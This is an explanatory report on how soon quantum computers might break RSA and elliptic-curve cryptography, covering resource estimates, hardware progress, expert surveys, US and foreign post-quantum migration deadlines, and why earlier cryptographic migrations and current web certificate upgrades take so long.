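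The 10,000 in the title refers to ECC-256 and the smallest layout, which has 9,739 atoms. By the paper's formulas, that machine would take roughly 900 days to recover one key. A layout with about 12,000 atoms takes 264 days, and one with about 26,000 takes 10 days, although the abstract gives "a few days". The fastest layout must run up to 130 operations in parallel, using a technique that researchers have tested in simulation on only about ten. The millisecond figure is also a target, since recent experiments on smaller systems needed several milliseconds.

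A third approach uses cat qubits, which are superconducting qubits built so that one of the two main types of error is rare. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) gives estimates of 22,593 cat qubits to break RSA-2048 and at most 30,000 to break ECC-256.

| Estimate | Key | Physical qubits | Time per key | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | superconducting grid |
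| Gidney | RSA-2048 | under 1 million | under a week | superconducting grid |
| Babbush and colleagues | ECC-256 | under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes | superconducting grid |
| Cain and colleagues | ECC-256 | 12,000 | 264 days | neutral atoms |
| Cain and colleagues | ECC-256 | 26,000 | 10 days | neutral atoms |
| Cain and colleagues | RSA-2048 | 102,000 | 97 days | neutral atoms |
| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | cat qubits |
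| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* | ECC-256 | up to 30,000 | 1 hour | cat qubits |

The headline fall from 20 million qubits to 10,000 compares an eight-hour attack on RSA with a two-and-a-half-year attack on elliptic curves. For RSA-2048 alone, the requirement has fallen about twentyfold since 2019. The low figures for elliptic curves also matter, because web traffic and corporate networks rely heavily on elliptic-curve keys. David Shaw, chief analyst at the research firm GQI, argues that ECC-256 will become vulnerable much earlier than RSA-2048, and that the long-standing practice of dating Q-Day by RSA-2048 now looks "materially misguided".

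### The machines of late 2026

The largest working quantum computers have a few hundred physical qubits. IBM (2026) introduced a 120-qubit processor, Nighthawk r2, in September and says it can run more than 7,500 operations accurately. The next version should have 520 qubits, and IBM plans to link two of those in 2027. Cain and colleagues report that neutral-atom researchers have trapped 6,100 atoms in one array without computing on them, and have run error-corrected computations on about 500. Google's elliptic-curve attack would need about 4,000 times as many qubits as Nighthawk r2 has. Oratomic's ten-day version would need about 50 times as many atoms as anyone has computed with. Both comparisons assume that qubits would stay as accurate in much larger machines, which nobody has shown.

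Error rates are improving quickly. In October 2026 Quantinuum reported that its 98-qubit machine, Helios, had about five uncorrectable errors per million rounds of checking. Live Science's *A new record in quantum error correction* compares this with 772 for Google's 105-qubit Willow chip. Quantinuum tried three sizes of code, and each step up cut the errors about twelvefold, according to Lupa.cz's *Anthropic navrhuje kvantové obvody, rekordní opravy kvantových chyb, korekce v reálném čase*, a Czech news round-up. If each further step did the same, nine more would reach the reliability Gidney's attack needs. But that extrapolates far beyond the three sizes tested, and Quantinuum was testing how well Helios stores information, which is easier than computing with it.

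Progress on computing is harder to measure. OKDIARIO's *IBM, Oak Ridge y AMD estrenan una plataforma con 120 qubits* reports that IBM has run experiments with up to 70 logical qubits and 438 "hard operations", and notes that IBM does not define the term precisely. If a hard operation is roughly equivalent to a Toffoli gate, Google's attack needs about 160,000 times as many. A US Department of Energy competition aims for 100 logical qubits and 100,000 operations by the end of 2028, but the attack would still need 700 times as many operations.

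Counts of logical qubits mean little without their error rates. Lupa.cz's *Ještě přesnější kvantové hodiny, lepší kvantová Fourierova transformace, faktorizace čísla RSA‑896* reports that Infleqtion made 30 logical qubits out of only 80 atoms, but a group that small cannot protect its contents nearly as well as the blocks of thousands in Oratomic's design. Sandia National Laboratories in the US has developed a benchmark that measures the largest calculation a machine can complete. By that measure, current machines fall short of what many scientific problems require by a factor of about 100,000, according to Lupa.cz's *Postkvantově šifrovaná DNS, kvantový simulátor Nvidia, milník pro křemíkové kvantové počítače*.

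Several companies have published dates for closing the gap. Quantinuum expects an error-corrected machine called Apollo by 2029. IBM plans one called Starling for the same year and a larger one, Blue Jay, for 2033, according to Herald Business' *The wires, not the qubits, were holding quantum computers back*. These are product plans aimed at customers and investors, so planners can't take Z directly from them.

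### What the experts expect

The Global Risk Institute has surveyed specialists on the arrival date since 2019. Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, the newest edition, draws on answers from 26 experts in universities and industry around the world. On average, they put the chance of a cryptographically relevant quantum computer within 10 years at 28 to 49 per cent, the highest in the survey's history, and gave a higher chance within 15 years, according to Digital Watch's *Experts warn of potential quantum disruption to blockchain security*. Half of them put the 10-year chance at roughly 50 per cent or more, according to Yellow's *Breaking Bitcoin Encryption Now 49% Likely Within 10 Years*.

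The width of the range comes from the survey's method. Mosca and Piani (2024), in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary*, explain that each expert picks a band of likelihood for each time horizon, from 5 to 30 years. The lower average uses the bottom of every band, and the upper average uses the top. The width therefore reflects how coarse the bands are, and shows little about how much the experts disagree.

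For the 10-year horizon, the upper average was 31 per cent in 2023, 34 per cent in 2024 and 49 per cent in the newest edition. Some rise is automatic, because each edition's 10-year window ends later than the last one's. In the 2024 edition, the upper average was 14 per cent for 5 years and 34 per cent for 10, or about four points for each extra year. The rise from 2023 to 2024 was smaller than that, so it could have happened without anyone changing their mind. The 15-point jump since then is too large for the later window alone to explain.

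The survey has obvious weaknesses. Its sample of twenty-six people is small, they read the same papers, and both authors work for evolutionQ, Mosca's advisory company. It also dates quickly. A review on the PostQuantum website, also titled *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (2026), gives the report's date as 9 March 2026, so the experts answered before Oratomic published its estimate and probably before they could have seen Google's. Still, nobody has a better source of probabilities. On the upper reading of the 2024 edition, someone willing to accept a one-in-ten chance of failure had less than five years.

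### Why there may be little warning

Researchers have proposed tracking progress in quantum computing with a series of elliptic-curve challenges, from 6 bits to 256. Babbush and colleagues argue that an organisation that waits for small keys to be broken might not have time to migrate before large ones are broken too. They think quantum computing advances in jumps, each of which comes from solving an engineering problem such as getting errors below the threshold or linking separate modules. Once a team has solved all of these problems, making the machine bigger may be comparatively quick.

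Their own design shows how closely attacks on larger keys could follow attacks on smaller ones. It needs about 4.5 logical qubits per bit of key, or 144 for a 32-bit key and about 1,150 for a 256-bit one. The larger attack also needs many more gates but runs on the same kind of machine. They conclude that a public demonstration on a 32-bit curve would be "a potential signal that PQC adoption has already failed".

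There might be no public demonstration of a CRQC. Babbush and colleagues expect companies and governments to disclose less as they get closer to a working machine, and think late entrants could catch up quickly using stolen designs. The first public sign of a CRQC might be a cryptocurrency theft, because anyone can see the transactions. But a state with such a machine would have good reason not to steal coins and instead to quietly decrypt the encrypted data it has recorded.

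Better attack designs can also shorten Z suddenly, and AI is helping to find them. According to Lupa.cz, researchers from Harvard, Anthropic and the quantum company QuEra had language models write and repeatedly improve error-corrected quantum procedures. In eight test tasks, a combined measure of qubits and running time fell by a factor of between four and more than 9,100 compared with known designs. The largest reductions may be due as much to weak starting designs as to the models. None of the tasks was an attack on cryptography, but the same method applies to Shor's algorithm.

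### The case for doubt

Peter Gutmann and Stephan Neuhaus point out that quantum computers have factored only small numbers. IBM factored 15 in 2001, and more than two decades later the largest number a quantum computer has legitimately factored is 35, according to Schneier on Security's *Cheating on Quantum Computing Benchmarks* (2025), which discusses their paper. In that paper, *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records with an 8-bit Home Computer* (2025), Gutmann and Neuhaus matched the claimed records for larger numbers with a VIC-20 from 1981, an abacus and a dog.

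The joke works because of how researchers set those records. One trick is to choose a number whose two prime factors are almost equal. For example, the square root of 10,403 is just under 102, and 102 squared is 10,404, which is 1 more than 10,403. Since 1 is itself a square, the factors are 102 − 1 and 102 + 1, or 101 and 103. The same shortcut works for enormous numbers if their factors are close enough together, but key-generation rules keep the primes in real RSA keys far apart. The other trick is to have an ordinary computer simplify the problem before the quantum device starts.

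Gutmann and Neuhaus are right about the records, and planners should ignore any announcement of this kind. But the lack of real progress in factoring is poor evidence of how far away a CRQC is, or whether one is possible. A machine without error correction can run only a few thousand operations before errors swamp the result, so it can factor only toy numbers. A large error-corrected machine could go from toy numbers to real keys quickly. The record would therefore stay almost flat whether a CRQC was ten years away or impossible.

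This reply also means that people who expect a CRQC cannot cite small factorings as evidence either. Better evidence is whether logical error rates keep falling as codes grow, and recent results on that question favour the people who expect a CRQC. The sceptics' position would be much stronger if the twelvefold gains at Quantinuum faded at larger sizes, or if errors accumulated once machines computed with quantum information instead of just storing it. In the abstract of their talk at the OpenSSL Conference (2025), the two sceptics accept that Shor's algorithm could "fatally weaken" current public-key cryptography if engineers can build large enough machines.

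### Google's secret circuit

Researchers used to publish their attack designs in full, but Babbush and colleagues withheld theirs. They argued that the details could help an attacker, and that the usual embargo of a few months is too short because cryptography takes so long to replace. An unsupported claim might look like scaremongering, so they published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone check the claim without seeing the design.

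The statement concerns point addition, the elliptic-curve arithmetic that accounts for most of the attack's computation. The team wrote a program that takes a secret circuit, counts its parts and tests whether it adds points correctly on 9,000 random inputs. The program derives those inputs from the circuit itself, so the team could not pick easy ones. Proof software then produced a short certificate that the program had run as described and that the circuit had passed. Shor's algorithm needs only a circuit that gives correct results on most inputs.

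The certificate lets outsiders verify the number of logical qubits and gates, but the 500,000 physical qubits and the 18 minutes depend on further assumptions, which Google explains but cannot prove. The circuit's secrecy also makes the figures harder to reuse. When Cain and colleagues adapted the attack to neutral atoms, they had the gate counts but not the circuit, so they estimated the run time from the standard components they expected to account for most of it.

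Researchers outside Google soon began to catch up. In June, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026) openly described an alternative circuit. *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) describes a public competition to shrink the same kind of circuit. In September, Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) reported in *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* that competition designs had come in below Google's figures for its low-gate version, but cautioned that differences in counting rule out a formal comparison. In November, *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be* (2026) cited an estimate from Initio Intelligence that a whole attack on secp256k1 would take 25 to 28 million Toffoli gates and between 1,380 and 2,022 logical qubits. At Google's 15 microseconds per gate, 25 million gates would take about six minutes.

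Withholding the circuit seems to have delayed publication of comparable designs by a few months, and it gave outsiders a target to beat. It also makes Z harder to estimate. A published figure shows that an attack is possible with a machine of a certain size, but someone, especially an intelligence agency, may already have a secret design that needs a smaller one. Planners should treat the best public estimate as the most an attacker would need, though they can't know how much lower the best private estimate is.

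## How did governments and companies set their migration deadlines?

Officials had to write deadlines into orders and contracts without a reliable value for Z. The US government has done this several times since 2022, and it has moved its deadlines for the most sensitive systems about five years earlier.

### The US dates, 2022 to 2026

President Biden set the first target in May 2022 in National Security Memorandum 10 (NSM-10). The goal was to remove "as much of the quantum risk as is feasible by 2035" (quoted in Moody's 2023 slides, *NIST PQC The Road Ahead*), but it gave no deadline for any particular system.

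The NSA sets a separate schedule for national security systems, which include classified networks and others that the military and intelligence agencies depend on. It published the schedule in September 2022 with a list of approved algorithms, the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0). The NSA told suppliers to start using the new algorithms immediately for software and firmware signatures, and to use only those algorithms for them by 2030. It gave operating systems and cloud services until 2033 to switch completely. Later requirements cover equipment more broadly. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems*, all new commercial equipment for these systems must support quantum-resistant algorithms from 2027, and by 2030 owners must phase out older equipment that cannot run them.

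NIST, which writes the standards for civilian agencies, followed in November 2024 with a draft report, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (IR 8547; Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024). The report proposed dates for withdrawing approval from the old algorithms, whatever system they run in.

President Trump then brought the dates forward for part of the government. Executive Order 14412 of 22 June 2026 (some early reports number it 14409) requires agencies to move their "high value assets" and "high impact systems" to post-quantum key establishment by 31 December 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by 31 December 2031. High value assets are the information and systems whose loss would harm an agency most. High impact systems are those where a failure of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do severe damage. National security systems stay on the NSA's schedule.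 The Department of War issued its own strategy the same month, with deadlines of 2030 for high-impact systems and 2031 for the rest of the force.

The 2035 target still applies to every civilian system outside the priority groups, which probably means most civilian systems. News reports sometimes overstate the change. Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*, for example, reports that the deadline for the whole federal transition moved from 2035 to 2030.

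### Five phases, and a test for data

OMB had 90 days to turn the order into instructions and took two. Its memorandum, M-26-15, reuses the wording of 2022 with a new date, telling agencies to remove "as much quantum risk as feasible by December 31, 2030". Each agency had to submit a plan within 120 days, with the work in five phases:

1. In 2026 and 2027, agencies find out where they use vulnerable cryptography, assess the risks and appoint the people responsible.
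2. In 2027 and 2028, they run pilots and migrate a few priority systems early.
3. From 2028 to 2030, they move key establishment in all priority systems to the new algorithms.
4. In 2031, they do the same for signatures.
5. By 2035, they migrate everything else, as risk and the availability of commercial products allow.

OMB also widened the priority group beyond the order. Agencies must add any system that holds highly sensitive data or is particularly exposed to a quantum attack. They should also consider adding login systems that rely on vulnerable algorithms and systems with data "expected to remain mission-sensitive in 2030". An earlier version of this test used 2035, and auditors found that most agencies' inventories had missed some systems that met the 2035 test, according to Biometric Update's *GAO finds US agencies unprepared for quantum threats to digital identity*. As of mid-2026,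 the change lowers the threshold from about nine more years of sensitivity to about four.

The test is a simplified form of Mosca's inequality. It compares X with an assumed Z of about four years and leaves out Y, because it is meant to decide which systems migrate first. Leaving out Y can mislead an agency that applies the test only to the data it holds today. If a system's records stay sensitive for three years, today's records lose their sensitivity in 2029, so the system does not qualify for early migration and can wait until 2035. But a record it sends in 2034 will still be sensitive in 2037, and an attacker who gets a quantum computer in 2035 could read it.

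### The NIST report of October 2026

NIST published the final version of IR 8547 on 27 October 2026, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST Issues Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition Report* confirms. NIST's own overview page, *Post-quantum cryptography*, describes it only as a new report. OMB had told agencies to align their plans with IR 8547, but those plans were due on 22 October, so agencies had to work from the draft.

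Under the report, NIST will deprecate the vulnerable public-key algorithms after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) explains that an owner may keep using a deprecated algorithm after assessing and accepting the risk, while a disallowed one is prohibited for the stated purpose. The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* (2026) adds that NIST intends the years between 2030 and 2035 for lower-risk systems held back by old equipment, and that this period does not relax the order's deadlines.

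NIST's final version seems to deprecate stronger algorithms after 2030 as well as weaker ones. The draft deprecated only weaker keys, such as RSA-2048, after that date and did not restrict stronger ones until 2035. Cybersecurity360's *Crittografia post-quantistica* (2026), an Italian account of the final text, lists the signature algorithm EdDSA among those deprecated after 2030, though every version of EdDSA is too strong to have fallen under the draft's 2030 date.

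NIST says the deadlines "leave little margin", as quoted by Coker (2026) in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*. Earlier cryptographic transitions took 10 to 20 years from the publication of a standard to its full use, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*. At that pace, the transition to the August 2024 standards would finish between 2034 and 2044. The order allows a little over six years for key establishment and a little over seven for signatures, though only in priority systems.

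### Other governments, and the companies

Other governments follow a similar pattern, with an early deadline for a plan, a later one for sensitive systems and a last one for everything else. The foreign dates in this table come from roadmaps those governments published by 2025.

| Who | First step | Most sensitive systems | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| US civilian agencies | plans by October 2026 | keys by end of 2030, signatures by end of 2031 | 2035 |
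| US national security systems | new purchases from January 2027 | incompatible equipment out by 2030 | 2035 |
| UK | inventory and first plan by 2028 | 2031 | 2035 |
| European Union | national plans under way by end of 2026 | end of 2030 | 2035, as far as feasible |
| Canada | departmental plans by April 2026 | end of 2031 | end of 2035 |
| Australia | plan by end of 2026, work on critical systems begun by end of 2028 | end of 2030 | end of 2030 |
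| Google, Cloudflare, Microsoft | | 2029 | 2029 |

Coker writes that Canada, Australia, Japan and the UK have set milestones between 2028 and 2030 for critical government systems. The UK and Canadian roadmaps give dates at least a year later for finishing the migration of those systems. Coker may be counting first steps, or the two governments may have moved their dates since 2025.

Unlike the other governments, Australia gives its less sensitive systems no extra years. The UK's schedule is the most relaxed at the start, with the inventory not due until 2028. The US order separates key establishment from signatures, which the headline dates elsewhere do not.

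The three companies plan to finish a year or two before the US government's priority systems and six years before the rest of its systems. In 2025 Microsoft planned to finish by 2033, but its target is now four years earlier. These companies can migrate faster than agencies that depend on outside suppliers because they control both ends of much of their traffic and can update their software centrally. Their dates are also only promises, which no regulator enforces.

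### How a date becomes an obligation

A deadline alone changes little, because most of the officials who must meet it in 2030 have more urgent work in 2026. The US order and memorandum therefore tie their deadlines to particular functions, systems, people and purchases.

Deadlines for keys come before those for signatures because attackers can record traffic protected by today's keys and decrypt it later, which they can't do with signatures. But a single signature deadline doesn't suit devices whose verification keys can't be changed, because they need the new signatures when an agency buys them. The NSA allowed for this by starting with firmware. According to MeriTalk, NIST's report also requires manufacturers to build quantum-resistant signatures into long-lived devices that cannot update the code that checks signatures.

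Some deadlines prepare for later ones. Agencies must support TLS 1.3 by 2 January 2030, because the standard way to add post-quantum key establishment to web connections works only in that version. NIST must finish a pilot migration of some of its own systems by the end of 2027, which should reveal problems while agencies can still adjust their plans. It must also speed up the testing that cryptographic products need before agencies can use them.

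The order makes one person in each agency answerable for its migration, including any missed deadlines. Agency heads had 30 days to name a migration lead, who reports to the chief information officer and manages the inventory and the plan, and to send that person's contact details to the White House. For national security systems, the director of the NSA must report progress to the president every year until the migration is complete. OMB warns that migration cannot be the technology office's responsibility alone and asks agencies to define roles across their leadership. These requirements do not provide money or skilled staff.

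Procurement is probably the most powerful of these tools, because the government buys most of its cryptography inside other products. Purchase rules directly change the terms of Mosca's inequality. The NSA's 2027 rule ends Y, the migration time, for new commercial equipment. Its 2030 phase-out cuts X, the service life, for equipment already in use, so a router bought in December 2026 and expected to last ten years can be used for only about four. The purchase rule costs less than it seems to, since the buyer was going to pay for a new router anyway.

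For civilian contractors, the order tells the council that writes federal purchasing rules to propose an amendment within 180 days, by 19 December 2026. The amendment would require "covered contractors" to comply with NIST's standards, including the post-quantum ones, by the end of 2030. Those standards cover both key establishment and signatures, and the clause sets no separate date for signatures, so read literally, it would require contractors to finish signatures a year before the agencies they serve. The order does not define "covered", and a proposed rule must go through public comment, so the final obligation may differ.

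*Quantum Readiness Is a Boardroom Issue* (National Law Review, 2026) points out that federal deadlines do not automatically bind private firms. Government purchasing still spreads them, because a supplier that builds a quantum-resistant product for the government will usually sell the same product to everyone. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and the G7's cybersecurity working group have warned firms that delay could shut them out of public contracts, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA, G7 Urge Post-Quantum Cryptography Action*. Firms also have a legal incentive, according to the National Law Review article. US law protects trade secrets only if the owner takes reasonable measures to keep them secret, and a migration plan can count as one such measure.

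ExecutiveGov's *NSA, CISA, ASD Issue Vendor PQC Readiness Questions* describes 19 pages of questions for buyers to ask suppliers, which US and Australian agencies published in November 2026. The agencies tell buyers to ask for release dates for specific products and versions that leave time for testing before the end of 2030. They also tell buyers to ask whether a device can accept new signatures without being replaced, and to be wary of suppliers who charge extra for post-quantum protection.

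### Do the dates follow from the inequality?

Neither the order nor OMB's memorandum contains a calculation. The order gives no estimate of Z, and OMB says only that a CRQC may arrive in the coming decade. But one can work backwards from the dates to see what they imply.

They imply little about the deadline for key establishment. No deadline could have satisfied the inequality for data with a 25-year shelf life, such as medical records. For such data, the inequality implies only that migration should finish as soon as possible, which depends on budgets, suppliers and staff.

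Signature deadlines can be tested more precisely against forecasts of a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC). A straight line between the 5-year and 10-year upper averages in the Global Risk Institute's 2024 survey gives about a 22 per cent chance of a CRQC by the end of 2031. The government accepts far more risk with its 2035 deadline for ordinary systems. On the newest survey's 10-year figures, the chance that attackers can forge signatures before then is between one in four and one in two. That risk is more reasonable than it sounds because some of these systems protect little of value.

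The companies' dates fit the inequality better. According to National Law Review, Google is among the industry leaders who say Q-Day could come as early as 2029, and Google aims to finish its own migration that year. Microsoft has warned that a CRQC could appear within five years and aims to finish in about three. Both firms seem to have chosen an early but plausible date for a CRQC and planned to be ready by then.

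The federal dates seem to reflect purchasing cycles and earlier commitments. NIST had settled on 2030 before the quantum threat determined its schedule. In its 2020 guidance on managing keys, it planned to stop approving RSA-2048 and other keys of similar strength after that year, because ordinary computers were getting faster. Its 2024 draft relaxed this to deprecation, so that organisations could move straight to post-quantum algorithms instead of changing twice. The NSA had also chosen 2030 for several kinds of equipment, so the June order adopted a year that suppliers were already working towards.

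OMB also requires agencies to fit the upgrades into cloud migrations and hardware replacements they have already scheduled, and the last phase depends on what products suppliers offer. The order applies only "subject to the availability of appropriations", so Congress can delay the programme by not funding it.

The dates don't come from a proper budget either. OMB (2024) gave Congress only a rough estimate of about $7.1 billion for priority systems from 2025 to 2035, or about $700 million a year. MeriTalk's *GAO* reports that a significant part of that was for replacing old equipment that cannot run the new algorithms. Doing the same work in five years would double the annual cost. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in the same review that none of the 24 largest agencies had fully worked out what it needed to spend.

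The inequality therefore influenced the sequence of the work more than the dates. It explains why keys come before signatures and long-lived data comes first. It probably also contributed to the decision to move the dates at all, since public estimates of the resources needed for an attack had fallen sharply in the months before the order. The choice of 2030 over 2029 or 2032 seems to have depended more on the schedule that NIST and the NSA had already given suppliers.

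### Too late, or too hasty?

The case that 2031 is too late rests mainly on the companies' dates. If a CRQC arrives at the end of 2029, attackers would have two years to forge signatures in the government's most important systems and up to six years in the rest. Goldberg and Voci welcomed the order for Cloudflare and praised its choice of NIST's algorithms, but the company has set itself the earlier date. That date is weak evidence of what a government could achieve, though better evidence of what a well-informed company considers prudent, because Cloudflare sells post-quantum services and can move faster than a ministry with forty-year-old payroll software.

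*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the NSA urged the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their migrations. On the same day the NSA and two other agencies disclosed that several AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA changed no deadline, and its 2027 purchase rule was a month from taking effect. *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (The Block, 2026) quotes Nic Carter, a cryptocurrency investor, who suggested that the NSA may have issued the advisory because it was worried about the lattice result, or because a laboratory had found a faster way to break the old algorithms on ordinary computers. The article gives no evidence for the second explanation, and the advisory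 makes sense without it.

The expert survey does not support the "low" probability that FedScoop's *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says* gives for a CRQC as soon as the 2030s. If the probability were low, agencies would be scrapping working equipment early to meet a remote danger. The article covers a GAO audit whose evidence ends in September 2025, before the 2026 attack designs that need fewer resources. GAO itself called the chances within a decade uncertain and the possible damage catastrophic.

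A better argument for patience is that an agency that hurries commits itself to lattice cryptography just as researchers are finding new ways to attack it. The cryptographers who reviewed Anthropic's findings still advised everyone to keep migrating. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT recommends hybrids, according to Free Press Journal. But OMB calls them an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap", so an agency that uses one may have to migrate twice.

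Haste can also produce plans that are never carried out. GAO found that only one of the 24 agencies had a complete, prioritised inventory of its vulnerable systems, and none had tested post-quantum cryptography in its own environment. Those findings predate the order, and the named leads and compulsory plans may have improved matters since. But agencies that far behind may meet the deadline by counting fewer systems as high impact, which would defeat the deadline's purpose.

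Purchase rules answer both complaints better than the rest of the programme does. If Q-Day comes late, the buyer has paid a little more for equipment it needed anyway, and if it comes early, the buyer avoids having to tear out hardware that an attacker can fool.

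## Why does a cryptographic migration take so long?

The US order allows about six years for key establishment. Two earlier migrations, away from the DES cipher and the SHA-1 hash function, have each taken about 25 years.

### Two earlier migrations

The US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. Its key had only 56 bits, and in the same year the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman warned that a $20 million machine could try every key in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours. NIST approved a stopgap in 1999, Triple DES, which runs DES three times with two or three keys. It approved the AES cipher in 2001 and withdrew DES in 2005. In the NIST white paper *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility*, Barker, Chen and colleagues (2025) count 23 years from the AES standard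 until NIST disallowed Triple DES in 2024.

SHA-1 condenses a file into a short fingerprint, called a hash. Signers sign the hash instead of the whole file, so anyone who can make two files with the same hash can move a signature from one to the other. In 2005 researchers showed that making two such files took less work than SHA-1's designers had intended. In 2006 NIST urged federal agencies to stop relying on SHA-1 signatures by the end of 2010. In 2017 researchers from Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different PDF files with the same hash. NIST now recommends moving away from SHA-1 completely by the end of 2030.

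| | First serious warning | Practical break | Final withdrawal | Warning to break | Break to withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES | 1977 | 1998 | 2005 | 21 years | 7 years |
| SHA-1 | 2005 | 2017 | 2030 (planned) | 12 years | 13 years |

The end date of a migration depends on its slowest users. Web browsers stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates in early 2017, about 12 years after the warning, and most of the time after that went on systems that were harder to change. Users of Triple DES also had little reason to hurry, because attacks on it stayed impractical for most purposes. A determined organisation could therefore probably migrate faster than these histories suggest, but they are a fair guide to how long the slowest users take.

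NIST usually estimates that a new cryptographic standard takes 10 to 20 years to reach full use, because several of the steps are slow. Moody and colleagues explain that companies first have to build the algorithm into products, and customers then have to buy the products and fit them into their own systems. The post-quantum migration is larger than earlier ones because it replaces every public-key algorithm in common use instead of just one, but its planners have had more warning.

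### Finding and ranking the systems

An organisation has to find where it uses cryptography before replacing it. Applications rely on software libraries, network protocols, hardware that stores keys, and the systems that issue certificates. An application can't move to a new algorithm until everything it relies on supports that algorithm.

The US Office of Management and Budget's *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2024) calls a comprehensive inventory the baseline for a successful migration. Automated tools can't scan every part of an agency's network, so staff must also research each piece of hardware and software by hand every year. The inventory should reveal early which systems can never run the new algorithms, since one such system can delay the migration of every system that communicates with it. Many systems won't send data without an encrypted connection, so upgrading only one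 end of a link may break it.

Goldberg and Voci warn against waiting for a full inventory before starting. An inventory can take a whole procurement cycle to compile and may be out of date when finished. It also lists keys without showing what they are for, and it misses systems that should use encryption but don't. They would instead ask what damage a compromise of each system would do, how likely that is, which remedies are feasible and what else each remedy depends on. They put traffic that crosses the public internet first because it is the easiest to record. An owner can send this traffic through a post-quantum tunnel before upgrading the applications at either end.

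Cloudflare sells such tunnels, but experience supports its argument. Agencies have had orders to compile inventories since November 2022, and GAO still found almost none complete. In 2023, Cloudflare instead told all its engineering teams to stop work, check which connections their products secured and upgrade them. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) calls this by far the company's biggest post-quantum job. Most of the upgrades were simple, and routine software updates had already done the work for many teams, but finding that out took time.

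The right approach depends on how closely the systems are connected. An owner can usually change the key exchange on one link without knowing about the others, so there is little reason to wait for a full list of systems. Signatures need more preparation, because a forgotten device that recognises only the old signatures will stop working once the owner retires the old keys.

### Hybrid key exchange

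Most websites that have migrated use a hybrid of ML-KEM and X25519, an elliptic-curve key exchange. The browser and server run both and derive their session keys from the two shared secrets combined.

The old half of the exchange, X25519, protects connections if someone finds a mathematical way to break lattices or if the new code contains a programming error. KyberSlash, a flaw in many implementations of ML-KEM's predecessor, including Cloudflare's, let attackers learn about secret keys by timing the calculations. It did not affect web connections, but a similar mistake might. X25519 adds only 64 bytes to the exchange, so operators can keep it even after a quantum computer makes it useless, and avoid a second migration to remove it.

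ML-KEM's messages are much larger than those of the key exchange it replaces, and even its smallest version sends 1,568 bytes. For decades a browser's opening message almost always fitted into a single network packet, and some makers of network equipment assumed it always would. When Google and Cloudflare tried larger messages in 2018, a small but significant share of users lost their connections, and Google's Chrome team had to ask the makers of the faulty products to fix them. Cloudflare thinks that without those faults, Chrome would have expanded its use of post-quantum key exchange about five years earlier.

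Chrome ran its first trial in July 2016 and turned the hybrid on by default for desktop in March 2024. By October 2025 the hybrid protected half of the human traffic to Cloudflare's network, and by June 2026 it protected over two-thirds of browser traffic, according to Goldberg and Voci. This is the easy part of the migration, usually just a software update, and it still took about nine years from the first trial to half the traffic.

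The two-thirds figure covers only the connection between the browser and Cloudflare, which often passes requests on to a customer's own server. Cloudflare Radar's *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide* shows that only 3.7 per cent of those servers supported post-quantum key exchange in October 2025, up from 0.5 per cent in 2023. A medical form could therefore have post-quantum protection on its way to Cloudflare but not from there to the customer's server. The two-thirds figure also overstates adoption across the web, because Cloudflare switched on the new key exchange for nearly all its customers. A scan of the 100,000 most popular sites in September 2025 found that 39 per cent supported it.

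### Why signatures lag behind

In October 2025, half of Cloudflare's human traffic already had post-quantum encryption, but no public website used a post-quantum certificate. A certificate is a signed statement from a certificate authority that a public key belongs to a particular site. Cloudflare plans to issue post-quantum certificates for general use in the first quarter of 2027, according to Help Net Security's *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027* (2026). Until such certificates spread, almost no web traffic will have authentication that could withstand a quantum computer.

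Size is one reason. A first visit to a typical site involves five signatures:

- The certificate authority signs an intermediate certificate.
- The holder of the intermediate certificate signs the site's certificate.
- Two public logs, which exist to expose wrongly issued certificates, each sign a receipt.
- The site signs the handshake.

During the handshake that opens a secure connection, a website sends five signatures and two public keys. At the smallest standard size of ML-DSA, a signature takes 2,420 bytes, against 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature, and a public key takes 1,312. Together these come to about 14,700 bytes, while the median set of certificates today is 3,200. The extra data would more than double the traffic on most new connections. Cloudflare estimates that even 9,000 extra bytes would slow the handshake by about 15 per cent, and Chrome's team wants to keep the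 slowdown under 10 per cent. Some network equipment also fails when the certificates exceed about 10,000 bytes.

Cloudflare and Google are working on Merkle Tree Certificates to get around this. A certificate authority signs one short value that represents a large batch of certificates, and browsers fetch that value in advance. The site then sends a proof of fewer than 800 bytes that its certificate belongs to the batch. This proof replaces every signature except the one on the handshake.

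The other reason is that many organisations have to act. Certificate authorities keep their signing keys in tamper-resistant hardware, so manufacturers must add the new algorithms and auditors must approve the result. The operators of the public logs have to upgrade, and browser makers must agree to trust the new certificates. Old devices make this harder, because certificate authorities often expect their certificates to last for decades and many phones no longer receive updates. To reach those phones, Cloudflare is buying an existing authority's root key that the phones already trust.

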